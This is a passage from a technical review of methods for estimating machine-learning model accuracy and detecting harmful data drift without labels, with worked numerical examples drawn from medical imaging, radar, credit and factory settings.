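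*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes this kind of failure as frequent under covariate shift, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that calibration gets worse even where accuracy is partly preserved. Kivimäki and colleagues point out that the most cited evidence comes only from image classifiers whose developers had corrected them by temperature scaling. This common correction divides a model's raw scores by a constant, T, before converting them to probabilities. If two classes have raw scores 3 apart, the confidence is 95%, and setting T to 2 lowers it to 82%. Developers choose T using labelled data, and a single constant still gives clean and crushed bottles the same confidence if their raw scores are the same.

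Kivimäki and colleagues therefore tried seven other kinds of classifier on artificial data. Each case was a point on a plane and had one of two labels. They raised the share of hard points from 20% to 60% without changing the right answer for any point, and estimated accuracy from batches of 500 points.

The results depended much more on the model than on the shift. In one scenario the label depended on the distance from a circle, which logistic regression fits poorly because it can only draw a straight boundary. After a calibration step, its calibration error on the original mix was only 0.1%. After the largest shift, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, close to chance, but its average confidence was still about 79%, which was 26.8 points too high. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and can follow a curve, had seemed no better calibrated before the shift. Its accuracy fell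 from 92.0% to 87.0%, and its average confidence was off by only one point.

Across all the models and shifts, the error in average confidence rose with the calibration error, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in the two scenarios. However, engineers need labels to measure calibration error, and there was no sign of a problem with the logistic regression before the shift.

### How ATC did on real data

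Garg and colleagues tested ATC on artificial shifts, such as 19 kinds of image damage at five strengths each, and on natural ones. The natural shifts were newly collected photographs, sketches, satellite images from later years, and product reviews by people whose reviews were not in the training data. They used standard image networks and a small language model, DistilBERT, and applied temperature scaling before computing each estimate. They needed labels from the new data only to check the estimates.

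The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. The ATC column uses negative entropy instead of plain confidence. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the answers, so it distinguishes a model that splits its probability between two answers from one that splits it among ten.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidence | ATC |
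|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: new photographs and sketches | 6.02 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10: damaged images | 11.91 | 11.08 | 3.87 |
| Digits from other sources | 14.81 | 14.56 | 3.50 |
| Amazon: new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.59 |
| Online comments about particular groups | 11.03 | 10.99 | 7.14 |
| Nonliving-26: familiar kinds of object | 16.14 | 15.58 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26: new kinds of object | 29.87 | 29.31 | 18.26 |

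ATC was clearly the best of the three. Garg and colleagues report an average error of 0.4 to 5.8 points on most of the benchmarks, though its error on the online comments was outside that range.

The last row is the most worrying. Nonliving-26 has broad classes, and its harder test uses kinds of object within each class that were missing from the training data. This is like teaching a model the class "dog" with terriers and spaniels, then testing it only on poodles. With an average error of 18 points, a model with an estimated accuracy of 82% could have a true accuracy of 64%. On three similar benchmarks with new kinds of object, ATC's error was between 6.6 and 11.4 points. Unfamiliar kinds of case are common after deployment, and a monitor would be most valuable for them.

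Garg and colleagues explain ATC's successes with a small mathematical model. A classifier uses one feature that always points to the right answer and a shortcut that usually does. Suppose the shortcut is wrong in 20% of the labelled cases and the classifier gets half of those wrong, for an error rate of 10%. If the shortcut is wrong in 36% of the new cases, the error rate rises to 18%. The share of cases below the confidence threshold also rises from 10% to 18%, because the shortcut is wrong in all of the low-confidence cases. ATC therefore estimates accuracy at 82%, which is exactly right.

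This works because the misleading cases became more common but did not change. If the reliable feature also becomes weaker, so that its strongest readings disappear, ATC overestimates accuracy. Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift.

Unlike Garg and colleagues, Kivimäki and colleagues found that average confidence usually beat ATC. On their artificial data, with calibrated scores, average confidence had a mean error of 1.3 points against ATC's 4.9 when the boundary was straight, and 4.2 against 12.6 when it was circular. But they mostly tested models that stayed fairly well calibrated, while Garg and colleagues mostly tested image networks, which tend to become overconfident on unfamiliar data. Average confidence is probably the better starting point for a decision-tree model on a bank's records, and ATC for a neural network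 that classifies photographs. Neither study gives engineers a way to confirm their choice once the labels have run out.

### Calibrating each class separately

A single correction can also hide errors that cancel out between classes. In an invented example, a skin-lesion classifier calls 900 lesions harmless, with a mean confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 95%. It calls another 100 dangerous, with a mean confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 78%. Mean confidence and accuracy over all 1,000 are both 93.3%, so the classifier looks perfectly calibrated. At a specialist clinic, half of its answers are "dangerous". If accuracy and mean confidence for each answer stay the same, overall accuracy falls to 86.5%, but mean confidence falls to 78.5%, which exaggerates the loss of accuracy.

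*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that can fit a separate temperature, confidence difference or ATC threshold for each class, meaning each answer the model might give. In the example, MOVAL would lower the confidence of every "harmless" answer by two points and raise that of every "dangerous" answer by 18.

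Li and colleagues tested correction by class on three image-classification tasks with 197 shifts in total. Two tasks used everyday images with artificial damage, and the third used images of skin lesions from seven outside collections. In all three, some classes were much rarer than others. Correcting by class modestly reduced the average error in estimated accuracy, from 6.64 to 5.81 points. The error fell from 4.38 to 3.50 for ATC, and from 4.45 to 2.93 for ATC after temperature scaling. An ensemble that averages three of the corrected methods had an error of 3.09, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Li and colleagues picked a different combination for each task and measure, so the comparison may make the ensemble look somewhat better than it is.

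On the skin lesions alone, uncorrected average confidence was off by 20.8 points and the ensemble by 3.9. This is a big improvement on a realistic problem, but it comes from only seven collections.

MOVAL can also estimate measures other than accuracy, which matters in medical scans. A stroke lesion may fill so little of a brain scan that a model that never finds one can still be right about nearly every point in the image. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the F1 score, which here measures the overlap between the lesion the model marks and the one an expert marks. They trained their model on scans from one scanner. When they altered those scans artificially in 83 ways, the ensemble's estimate was off by an average of 2.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. On real scans from 12 other scanners, it was off by 25.5 points, compared with 40.5 for ATC without the class correction. MOVAL did help,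 but an estimate that is off by 25 points is of little use to a hospital.

Prostate scans did not show the same gap. The error was 1.7 points on artificial changes and 1.6 on real ones. An engineer who had only the artificial results for brains and prostates would have expected the tool to work about equally well on both.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how a machine takes an image. They assume that experts label lesions in the same way as before and that the patients are similar, and they offer no guarantee under other shifts. If the shift looks severe, they advise labeling a small sample from the new site. They also advise treating strong disagreement between different confidence scores as a warning in itself.

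### When the model is confidently wrong

All of these methods need at least some of the new errors to come with low confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where this condition largely failed to hold. The neural networks in the study had to pick out objects such as buoys and cargo ships from the radar echoes of waves, which change with the weather.

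They used 71 recordings of the sea off Yantai in China, made hourly over about three days. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each one on the other 70. They then grouped the results into bands by the detector's true error rate and gave each band equal weight. They chose this harsh weighting so that many easy hours would not hide a few disastrous ones.

For detectors that only had to tell targets from waves, average confidence was off by 32.17 points, difference of confidence by 31.45 and ATC by 27.09. The error was largest where the detector was failing most, because it still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. These estimates would therefore have misled an operator most when the detector most needed retraining.

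Zang and colleagues' own method, thresholded probabilistic optimal transport, was off by only 2.17 points. It also uses the share of each class in the training data. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 radar echoes in the training data contain a target. In rough seas, the detector reports 400 targets in 1,000 echoes, with 99% confidence on every echo. Average confidence would give an accuracy estimate of 99%. But if there are still only 100 targets, at least 300 of the reports must be false, and accuracy can't be above 70%.

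The method therefore pairs the detector's outputs with a set of labels in the old proportions, 100 targets and 900 waves, to minimize the total mismatch. In the example, 300 confident reports of a target have to be paired with the label "wave". Averaging the mismatches gives an estimated error of about 30%. The thresholded version instead counts the pairs whose mismatch is above a level set on labelled data, much as ATC does with confidence. With five classes instead of two, the thresholded version's error rose to 6.20 points, while average confidence was off by 38.28 points.

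The results are impressive, but they depend on the class shares staying the same. If a fishing fleet arrives and there really are 400 targets, the same calculation gives a 30% error rate for a detector that may be working perfectly. The radar recordings came from one site over a few days, so the test probably suited the method well.

Checking the class shares doesn't help against concept shift when the inputs stay the same. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes a simple case of this, in which random changes corrupt the labels regardless of the input. If a model with two possible answers has an accuracy of 90% and a mean confidence of 94%, and the right answer then flips in one case out of ten, its accuracy falls to 82% while its mean confidence stays at 94%. The 82% consists of the 81% of cases where the model was right before and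 nothing flipped, plus the 1% where a flip turned its mistake into a right answer.

The inputs haven't changed, and a fixed model gives the same output for the same input, so every confidence score stays the same. Average confidence remains at 94%, and the accuracy estimates from difference of confidence and ATC both remain at 90%. If someone checked 200 random cases against the right answers, they would expect accuracy of about 82%, give or take 5 points, which is enough to show that something had gone wrong.

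## Does a change in the input data mean that the model is failing?

Engineers can also compare the new inputs directly with the old ones as soon as the data arrive. A difference does not show whether the model has become less accurate.

### Four ways to measure a change

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of values of one variable, such as the ages of last year's applicants and this year's. For each age, it computes the share of each group that is that age or younger. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 30% of last year's applicants and 45% of this year's are 35 or younger, and the difference is smaller at every other age, the statistic is 0.15.

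Whether a gap of 0.15 sets off an alarm depends on the number of applicants. With n people in each group and no real change, a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This limit is 0.19 for 100 people per group, 0.06 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 100,000. A small lender could therefore miss a substantial change, and a large one would get an alarm for a gap of less than one percentage point.

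To calculate the population stability index, lenders take the share of customers in each score band i before, bᵢ, and the share now, aᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

In an invented example:

| Score band | Before | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln 1.75 = 0.084 |
| Medium risk | 50% | 45% | −0.05 × ln 0.90 = 0.005 |
| Low risk | 30% | 20% | −0.10 × ln 0.67 = 0.041 |

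The total is 0.13, or 13%, which is between the usual triggers for a moderate change (10%) and a severe change (25%). Swapping the "before" and "now" columns would still give 13%, so the index does not show whether applicants have become riskier or safer.

An X-ray contains many thousands of pixels, so testing one variable at a time is not practical. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It starts from a measure of similarity that is 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Then

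MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

If nothing has changed, old cases resemble new ones about as much as they resemble each other, and MMD² is close to 0. Suppose the old readings are 4 and 6 and the new ones are 2 and 8. Both pairs have a mean of 5, so comparing means would show no change. If similarity is e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two readings, the average similarity is 0.57 among the old readings, 0.50 among the new ones (counting each reading's similarity to itself), and 0.07 between old and new. MMD² is then 0.57 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.07 = 0.93.

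Engineers can judge whether such a discrepancy is large by shuffling the data. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared 200 old images with 200 new ones. They then mixed all 400 and, 999 times, split them at random into two groups of 200 and recomputed the discrepancy. A real discrepancy larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones triggers an alarm.

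Engineers can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. They mix equal numbers of old and new cases, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so it will be right about half the time. On 400 test cases, guessing would usually give between 45% and 55%, so a result of 58% suggests a real change. Engineers can then look at which inputs the classifier relied on.

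All of these tests can run on the raw inputs, on the features inside the model (as Deng and Zheng's distance did) or on the model's outputs. This choice can matter more than the choice of test.

### Large changes that do no harm

Badea and colleagues changed the features in ways that could not affect accuracy. The last layer of their classifiers computes each output as a weighted sum of features. If an output is 2a + b, raising feature a by 1 and lowering feature b by 2 leaves the output the same. With 1,024 features and only 18 outputs, a great many such changes are possible.

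They applied such changes to the features of 2,000 X-rays, at three strengths in each of two classifiers. No output changed by more than a rounding error. An MMD test raised an alarm in all six cases when run on the features and in none when run on the outputs. The alarms were correct, because the features had changed, but the classifiers were exactly as accurate as before.

Badea and colleagues then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. To find out which signals were related to worse predictions, they used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For each signal, they fitted a line to predict the increase in this score, then tested it on a kind of alteration and a classifier that they had left out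 of the fit.

Predicting harm from the change in the mean predicted probability gave an average error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for assuming that every alteration did the average amount of harm. The signals based on features did no better than this assumption. However, a feature signal predicted losses in AUROC with the smallest error, so the best signal depends on how the hospital measures harm.

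Neither classifier reached the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, so they repeated the experiment with two better classifiers. The feature test again flagged all six harmless changes. It missed all six changes that added a fixed amount to every output, while the output test detected the four largest. A feature test can therefore be too sensitive to harmless changes and still miss changes that affect the predictions.

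Some shifts even improve accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, which is about the largest drop that chance alone could cause in its samples of 1,280 cases. For a model that predicted income from 1994 US census data, switching the data from men to women raised accuracy by 9.5 points, because women's incomes were easier to predict.

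Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a Canadian hospital group, and a classifier for 14 conditions. Their monitor reduced each image to 512 numbers, appended the classifier's 14 outputs, and used MMD to compare recent images with earlier ones. It detected the first wave after a delay, but the classifier's average AUROC stayed roughly the same throughout.

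By that measure, a hospital that took the alarm as a sign of failure would have been wrong. But the measure is coarse because it averages over 14 conditions, and in later tests the scores for single conditions moved more than the averages did. The labels also came from a program that read radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues note that a shift could affect such a program too.

The monitor was also much more sensitive to some changes than to others. With 4,000 images in each group, adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 set off the alarm, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 or over to do so. With only 500 images, even adding 50% more men did not set it off. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

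### Failures that the inputs do not show

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that label-free monitors can detect only drift that affects the inputs. Fraudsters can therefore evade them. Solozobov describes attacks in which fraudsters change how they commit fraud but keep the overall pattern of transactions the same.

A failure of this sort can happen without an attacker, as with a risk model at the US Veterans Health Administration. The model predicts which patients will die or go to hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) followed it over five years, with more than five million patients a year. They treated the top 10% of scores as high risk and calculated precision, the share of these patients who did die or go to hospital.

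| Scores from December | Patients who died or went to hospital | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 16% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14% |

Nineteen inputs shifted over the whole period, including telehealth use, hospital stays and some blood tests, but the timing of these shifts doesn't match the fall in precision. Kolla and colleagues found most of the shifts between the 2019 and 2020 scores, while about two thirds of the fall in precision had already occurred by the 2019 scores. The data behind the 2019 scores date from before the pandemic reached the US, so they could not have reflected it. The outcomes for those scores came in the following months, when quarantine may have kept people out of hospital.

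The fall in the outcome rate explains most of the loss of precision. The top 10% always contains the same share of patients, so if fewer people fall ill, more of those in it must be false positives. If the model had caught the same share of true cases as in 2016 and wrongly flagged the same share of everyone else, the drop in the outcome rate from 3.8% to 3.0% would still have lowered precision from 18% to about 15%. AUROC stayed stable, and precision fell just as much when Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the shifted inputs.

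Once labels arrive, engineers can test directly for concept shift, a change in the right answer for the same inputs. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) trained a classifier to tell older fraud records from newer ones, first without the fraud labels and then with them. Concept shift would have made the labels useful to the classifier, but they didn't help. Although the inputs had shifted, a fraud model trained on the older records showed no significant loss of performance on the newer ones.

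### When alarms and harm coincide

Drift alarms sometimes accompany real drops in model performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) examined a model that predicts deaths within two weeks among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They compared several drift tests on artificial changes and chose MMD, applied to the model's outputs.

The alarm went off when Subasri and colleagues moved the model from community hospitals to academic ones, and the model's AUROC for patients aged 65 or over fell by 0.05. It also went off when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. It did not go off when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. It detected no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but it did detect one in April 2020 when the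 researchers looked at two weeks of data at a time.

The study reports losses only for shifts that the monitor detected. It shows that an alarm can be worth investigating, but gives little idea of how many harmful changes the monitor missed.

Simpler signals may be more useful than tests on patient characteristics. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, tracked four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation. Missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble, and worse performance was more closely associated with changes in how staff recorded and delivered data than with changes in the patients. The study covered only four anonymous systems, but counting missing values takes little effort and can help staff find a problem they can fix.

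### Why no better test can settle the question

Garg and colleagues proved that engineers can work out the accuracy of any classifier on new data if, and only if, their assumptions leave just one possible P(Y | X) for that data, which is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. Engineers wouldn't know this P(Y | X) even if they knew everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new inputs. The problem therefore doesn't come from weak tests or small samples.

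For the first half of the proof, suppose only one P(Y | X) is possible. The engineers can then calculate the probability that the classifier is wrong on each input and average these probabilities. For the second half, suppose two are possible. Payments of a certain kind might be fraudulent 80% of the time or 30% of the time, and the unlabelled payments would look the same in both cases. A classifier that approves all of these payments would be wrong on either 80% or 30% of them, so the engineers can't determine its error rate from the unlabelled data.

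The theorem applies to methods that must work for every classifier. With a particular classifier, fewer mistakes on some inputs could happen to offset extra mistakes on others, but engineers could not confirm this without labels.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the result with two bell curves. We can put numbers on their example with a hypothetical factory sensor that checks parts. Its readings centre on 0 for good parts and on 2 for faulty parts, both with a standard deviation of 1. Last month, 90% of parts were good. The best rule was to reject every part with a reading above 2.1, which gave an error rate of 7%.

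This month, the readings follow an equal mixture of the two curves. There are two simple explanations:

- **Label shift.** A worn tool is producing more faulty parts, and half of all parts are now faulty. Good and faulty parts each give the same readings as before.
- **Covariate shift.** High readings have become more common for some other reason, such as a new supplier of metal. A part with a given reading is as likely to be faulty as it was last month.

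Each explanation gives a different estimate of the error rate. Under label shift, the engineers reweight last month's mistakes by class. Faulty parts have gone from 10% to 50% of the total, so each missed fault counts five times. Good parts have gone from 90% to 50%, so each wrongly rejected part counts 0.56 times. Under covariate shift, they reweight by reading instead. Readings near 2.1 are 2.8 times as common as before, so every part with such a reading counts 2.8 times, whether it is good or faulty. For every 1,000 parts, the results are:

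| | Last month | This month, covariate shift | This month, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rejected | 62 | 239 | 239 |
| Parts actually faulty | 100 | 265 | 500 |
| Faults missed | 54 | 81 | 270 |
| Good parts rejected | 16 | 56 | 9 |
| Total errors | 70 | 137 | 279 |

The last two columns have the same sensor readings and the same number of rejected parts, but their error rates are 14% and 28%. More readings would not help, because the calculation assumes that the engineers know the new distribution perfectly.

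Acting on the wrong explanation can make matters worse. If half the parts are faulty, the best cut-off is 1 instead of 2.1, and moving it there reduces the errors from 279 to 159. Under covariate shift, the same move would raise them from 137 to 260. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a medical example, a study by Roschewitz and colleagues in which mistaking covariate shift for a change in how common a disease was could worsen a model's calibration.

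### What each method assumes

Every label-free estimate of accuracy therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, stated or not. In the factory, a model that was perfectly calibrated last month would have an average confidence of 86% this month. That figure would equal its accuracy under covariate shift but be 14 points too high under label shift. Zang and colleagues' radar method assumes that the share of each class has not changed, which is false under both explanations.

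Some newer methods aim to detect only harmful shifts. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one by Amoukou and colleagues, which trains a second model to predict the first one's errors and monitors those predictions. The second model learns from past errors, so its predictions can be misleading if new errors are of a different kind. Badea and colleagues tried a version of this method on their X-rays, but their second model explained less than a tenth of the variation in error. They consider that model too weak for a fair test of the method.

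An assumption is easier to defend when engineers know what caused the change. If they know that a new camera produces darker pictures, they can darken their old labelled pictures and measure the loss of accuracy. Leest and colleagues propose this kind of test. If the factory's engineers don't know the cause, they can at least calculate both error rates and plan for 28%. Even that estimate may be too low, because the true cause could be something else.

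### What a labelled audit adds

The factory can tell its two explanations apart with a small random sample of labels. If it takes 200 parts apart, it should find about 27 errors under covariate shift and 56 under label shift, give or take 5 or 6, so the two results would rarely overlap.

A guarantee for every class needs more labels. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many labels this takes for prediction sets. A prediction set is a short list of possible answers that a classifier gives instead of a single answer. The aim is that, for each class, the list includes the right answer at least 90% of the time.

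An average can hide serious failures. In one test, a classifier had to recognise 60 kinds of human action performed by people who were not in its training data. Its lists of possible actions, made with a threshold from the old data, contained the right action 88% of the time on average, but only 70% of the time for the worst action. When Han and colleagues moved to a dataset from different sensors, with five kinds of action, the average fell to 50% and the rate for the worst action fell to zero.

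They proved that unlabelled data cannot reliably fix this. Suppose a clinic receives two groups of new scans, A and B. A disease might occur only in group B, where the classifier recognises it easily, or in both groups, although the classifier gives it a low probability in group A. The scans are the same in both cases, so to be safe the clinic would have to list the disease for many scans in group A. These entries are unnecessary if the disease occurs only in group B. Any method that reaches 90% in both cases without new labels must produce unnecessarily long lists in one of them. The proof doesn't apply if engineers can justify an assumption such as pure label shift.

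The audit that Han and colleagues propose uses new labelled cases to set a separate threshold for each class. Each labelled case has a score for how poorly it fits its true class, and the list includes a class if a case's score for that class is below the threshold. The safest finite threshold is the highest score among the m labelled cases of a class. It is too low only if all m cases come from the best-fitting 90% of that class, which has probability 0.9ᵐ.

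With 60 classes and a total risk of 5%, the procedure allows each class a risk of 0.05 / (2 × 60), or about 0.04%. The smallest m for which 0.9ᵐ falls below this is 74, so the audit needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. With two classes, the same formula gives 42 per class. If a class has fewer labels than required, the procedure includes it in every list, which is safe but useless.

Even above the minimum, the guarantee makes the lists longer. With 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as long as lists from ordinary thresholds that used the same labels without the guarantee. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.3 times as long. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels.

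Rare classes increase the number of cases that need labels. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a hospital would have to label about 7,400 random cases to find 74 with the disease.

The sample must also match the current mix of cases, as Kore and colleagues warn. Suppose a model is right for 95% of men and 75% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because its patients were once 90% men. The check will show an accuracy of 93% even if nine in ten patients are now women and the true accuracy is 77%. A drift test on patients' sex would detect this change at once, and the hospital could then adjust its sample.

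## Does disagreement between models reveal errors?

Engineers can also train a second model for the same task and count how often the two models give different answers. If a question has only one right answer and the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may both be right or they may have made the same mistake.

### Why copies of a model disagree

A neural network starts training with random weights and processes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed controls both, so changing the seed produces a slightly different network from the same data.

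Suppose an app uses a neural network to tell crows from gulls. In the training photographs, every crow is black and stands in a park, and every gull is white and stands on a beach. A network can fit these photographs by relying on the bird's colour or on the background, and the random seed used in training affects which it relies on more. Networks trained with different seeds will all label a black bird in a park as a crow, but some will label a black bird on a beach as a crow and others as a gull, because both labels are consistent with the training photographs.

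Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Training on photographs of crows on beaches would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the task itself, so more training data won't remove it. If a photograph shows only a grey speck in the sky, nobody can tell which bird it is. Networks may disagree about the speck too, because tiny differences between them determine which answer each one gives.

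Suppose ten networks each give the speck a 50% chance of being a crow. For the black bird on the beach, five networks give 100% and five give 0%. In both cases, the average is 50% and the final answers may split five to five. Only the separate probabilities show that each network is uncertain about the speck, while the networks are confident about the beach bird but disagree. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that a plain disagreement rate measures the total of the two kinds of uncertainty.

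### When disagreement equals the error rate

Two networks that each get 10% of images wrong could disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they have no mistakes in common. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. The networks were trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When the networks also had separate training data, the average error was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%.

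Jiang and colleagues call this the generalisation disagreement equality:

E[disagreement between two networks] = E[error of one network]

where E means the average over many training runs. They proved that it holds if the networks are calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that of the images that 70% of the networks label as crows, 70% really are crows, and likewise for every other percentage and class.

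When 70% of the networks label an image as a crow and 30% label it as a gull, two randomly chosen networks disagree on it with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. The right answers for such images are split in the same proportions, with 70% showing crows and 30% showing gulls. On the crow images 30% of the networks are wrong, and on the gull images 70% are wrong, which gives an average error rate of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, also 42%. On average, a network therefore disagrees with the right answers as often as it disagrees with another network.

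The equality holds on average but not for each image. On some images the networks disagree more often than they are wrong, and on others less often, but the differences cancel out. The disagreement rate can therefore be a good estimate of how many answers are wrong without showing which ones.

### What happens when the data shift

The proof covers any new data on which the networks are still calibrated. But engineers need labels to check calibration, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, and with labels they could measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal therefore call the approach circular. They also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on familiar data, and was worse overall on images from another source. The proof's condition is therefore least likely to hold when disagreement is high, which is when engineers most need a good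 estimate.

Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem needs only one model that outputs probabilities. It is therefore closely related to the result for average confidence and has the same weakness. Still, error rose almost linearly with disagreement in their tests, so disagreement may be more useful in practice than the theory can explain.

The results under real shifts are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four picture styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks first trained on a large general collection of images, the equality roughly held for all but three combinations of styles. Garg and colleagues included the method in their tests of ATC, using two networks trained on the same data. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

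| New data | Disagreement | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: new photographs | 4.77 | 6.89 |
| CIFAR-10: damaged images | 6.55 | 11.91 |
| ImageNet: new photographs and sketches | 6.23 | 6.02 |
| Online comments about particular groups | 16.65 | 11.03 |
| Amazon: new reviewers | 17.87 | 2.38 |
| Digits from other sources | 24.42 | 14.81 |

Disagreement did better than average confidence on CIFAR-10 but far worse on the Amazon reviews. ATC had a smaller error than disagreement in all six rows. Both copies of the text model started from the same pretrained language model, DistilBERT, so they may have kept many of the same mistakes, which could explain the poor results on text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues found that pretrained image networks often satisfied the equality better than networks trained from scratch.

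### D3M: looking for the strongest disagreement

Two networks may agree on new data by chance, even though other networks that did equally well on the old data would disagree. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, therefore look for the strongest disagreement they can find. Their monitor, D3M, raises an alarm when a model seems to have got worse, but does not estimate its accuracy.

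D3M works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The engineers train a classifier whose last layer produces a bell curve for the raw score of each class, instead of a single number. By drawing scores from these curves, they can generate many alternative sets of answers from one network.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of old cases that they did not use in training, say 50 of them, and generate 5,000 alternative sets of answers. They record the largest share of the batch on which any set differs from the classifier's normal answers. They repeat this for 1,000 random batches, which gives a reference distribution of 1,000 maximum disagreement rates.
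3. **Deploy.** They compute the same maximum for a batch of 50 new cases. The alarm sounds if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of the reference distribution, where α is the false alarm rate they will accept.

If α is 10% and 100 of the 1,000 old batches had a maximum of 26% or more, the threshold is 26%. A new batch with a maximum of 34% would set off the alarm. The monitor needs no labels in the last two steps and no training data after deployment, which is useful to a hospital that can't keep patient records on every device.

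Nguyen and colleagues proved a guarantee for an idealised version of D3M, which searches through every model of a given type that is accurate enough on the old data. The proof assumes that there are two classes and that the shift is a covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Under a harmless shift, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow. Under a harmful shift, the monitor will probably sound the alarm if it has enough new cases and the maximum disagreement is higher on the new data than on the old.

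"Harmless" here means only that no alternative model disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on the old. A shift can fail this test even if the deployed model remains as accurate as before, and the limit on false alarms then doesn't apply.

The guarantee of detection can also fail, especially if the deployed model was already poor. If it gets 20% of old cases wrong, another model with the same error rate could disagree with it on up to 40% of them. A harmful shift that produces a maximum disagreement of 35% might go unnoticed, however many new cases the engineers collect. If both models had an error rate of 2%, they could disagree on at most 4% of old cases, so the same shift would stand out.

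Unlike the ideal version, the practical version draws an alternative answer for each case separately, using the model's own probabilities. At the standard temperature of 1, which Nguyen and colleagues used in most of their tests, the chance that a drawn answer differs from the normal one is one minus the model's confidence. As they describe it, D3M is therefore largely a test for falling confidence, and it would probably miss a model that is confidently wrong on the new data.

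Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with α set to 10%. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm at each batch size.

| Shift | 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1: newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

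D3M was very reliable with 200 cases but not with 10 or 20, except on the tissue slides. In a batch of ten, one answer changes the disagreement rate by ten percentage points, so chance has a large effect. Results also varied between training runs. For batches of 50 heart patients, the standard deviation of the detection rate was 33 points, so some runs must have missed most of the harmful batches.

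An older method, Detectron, did better than D3M in six of the nine comparisons on batches of up to 50 cases, but it needs the training data and has to retrain networks after deployment. On CIFAR-10.1, D3M did better than a test of the inputs. It raised an alarm for 74% of the batches of 50, compared with only 4% for a classifier trained to tell old photographs from new ones.

These detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues chose the monitor's settings partly by how well it detected each shift, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only training runs whose false alarm rate on old data was below 10%, but this is reasonable because engineers could make the same check before deployment.

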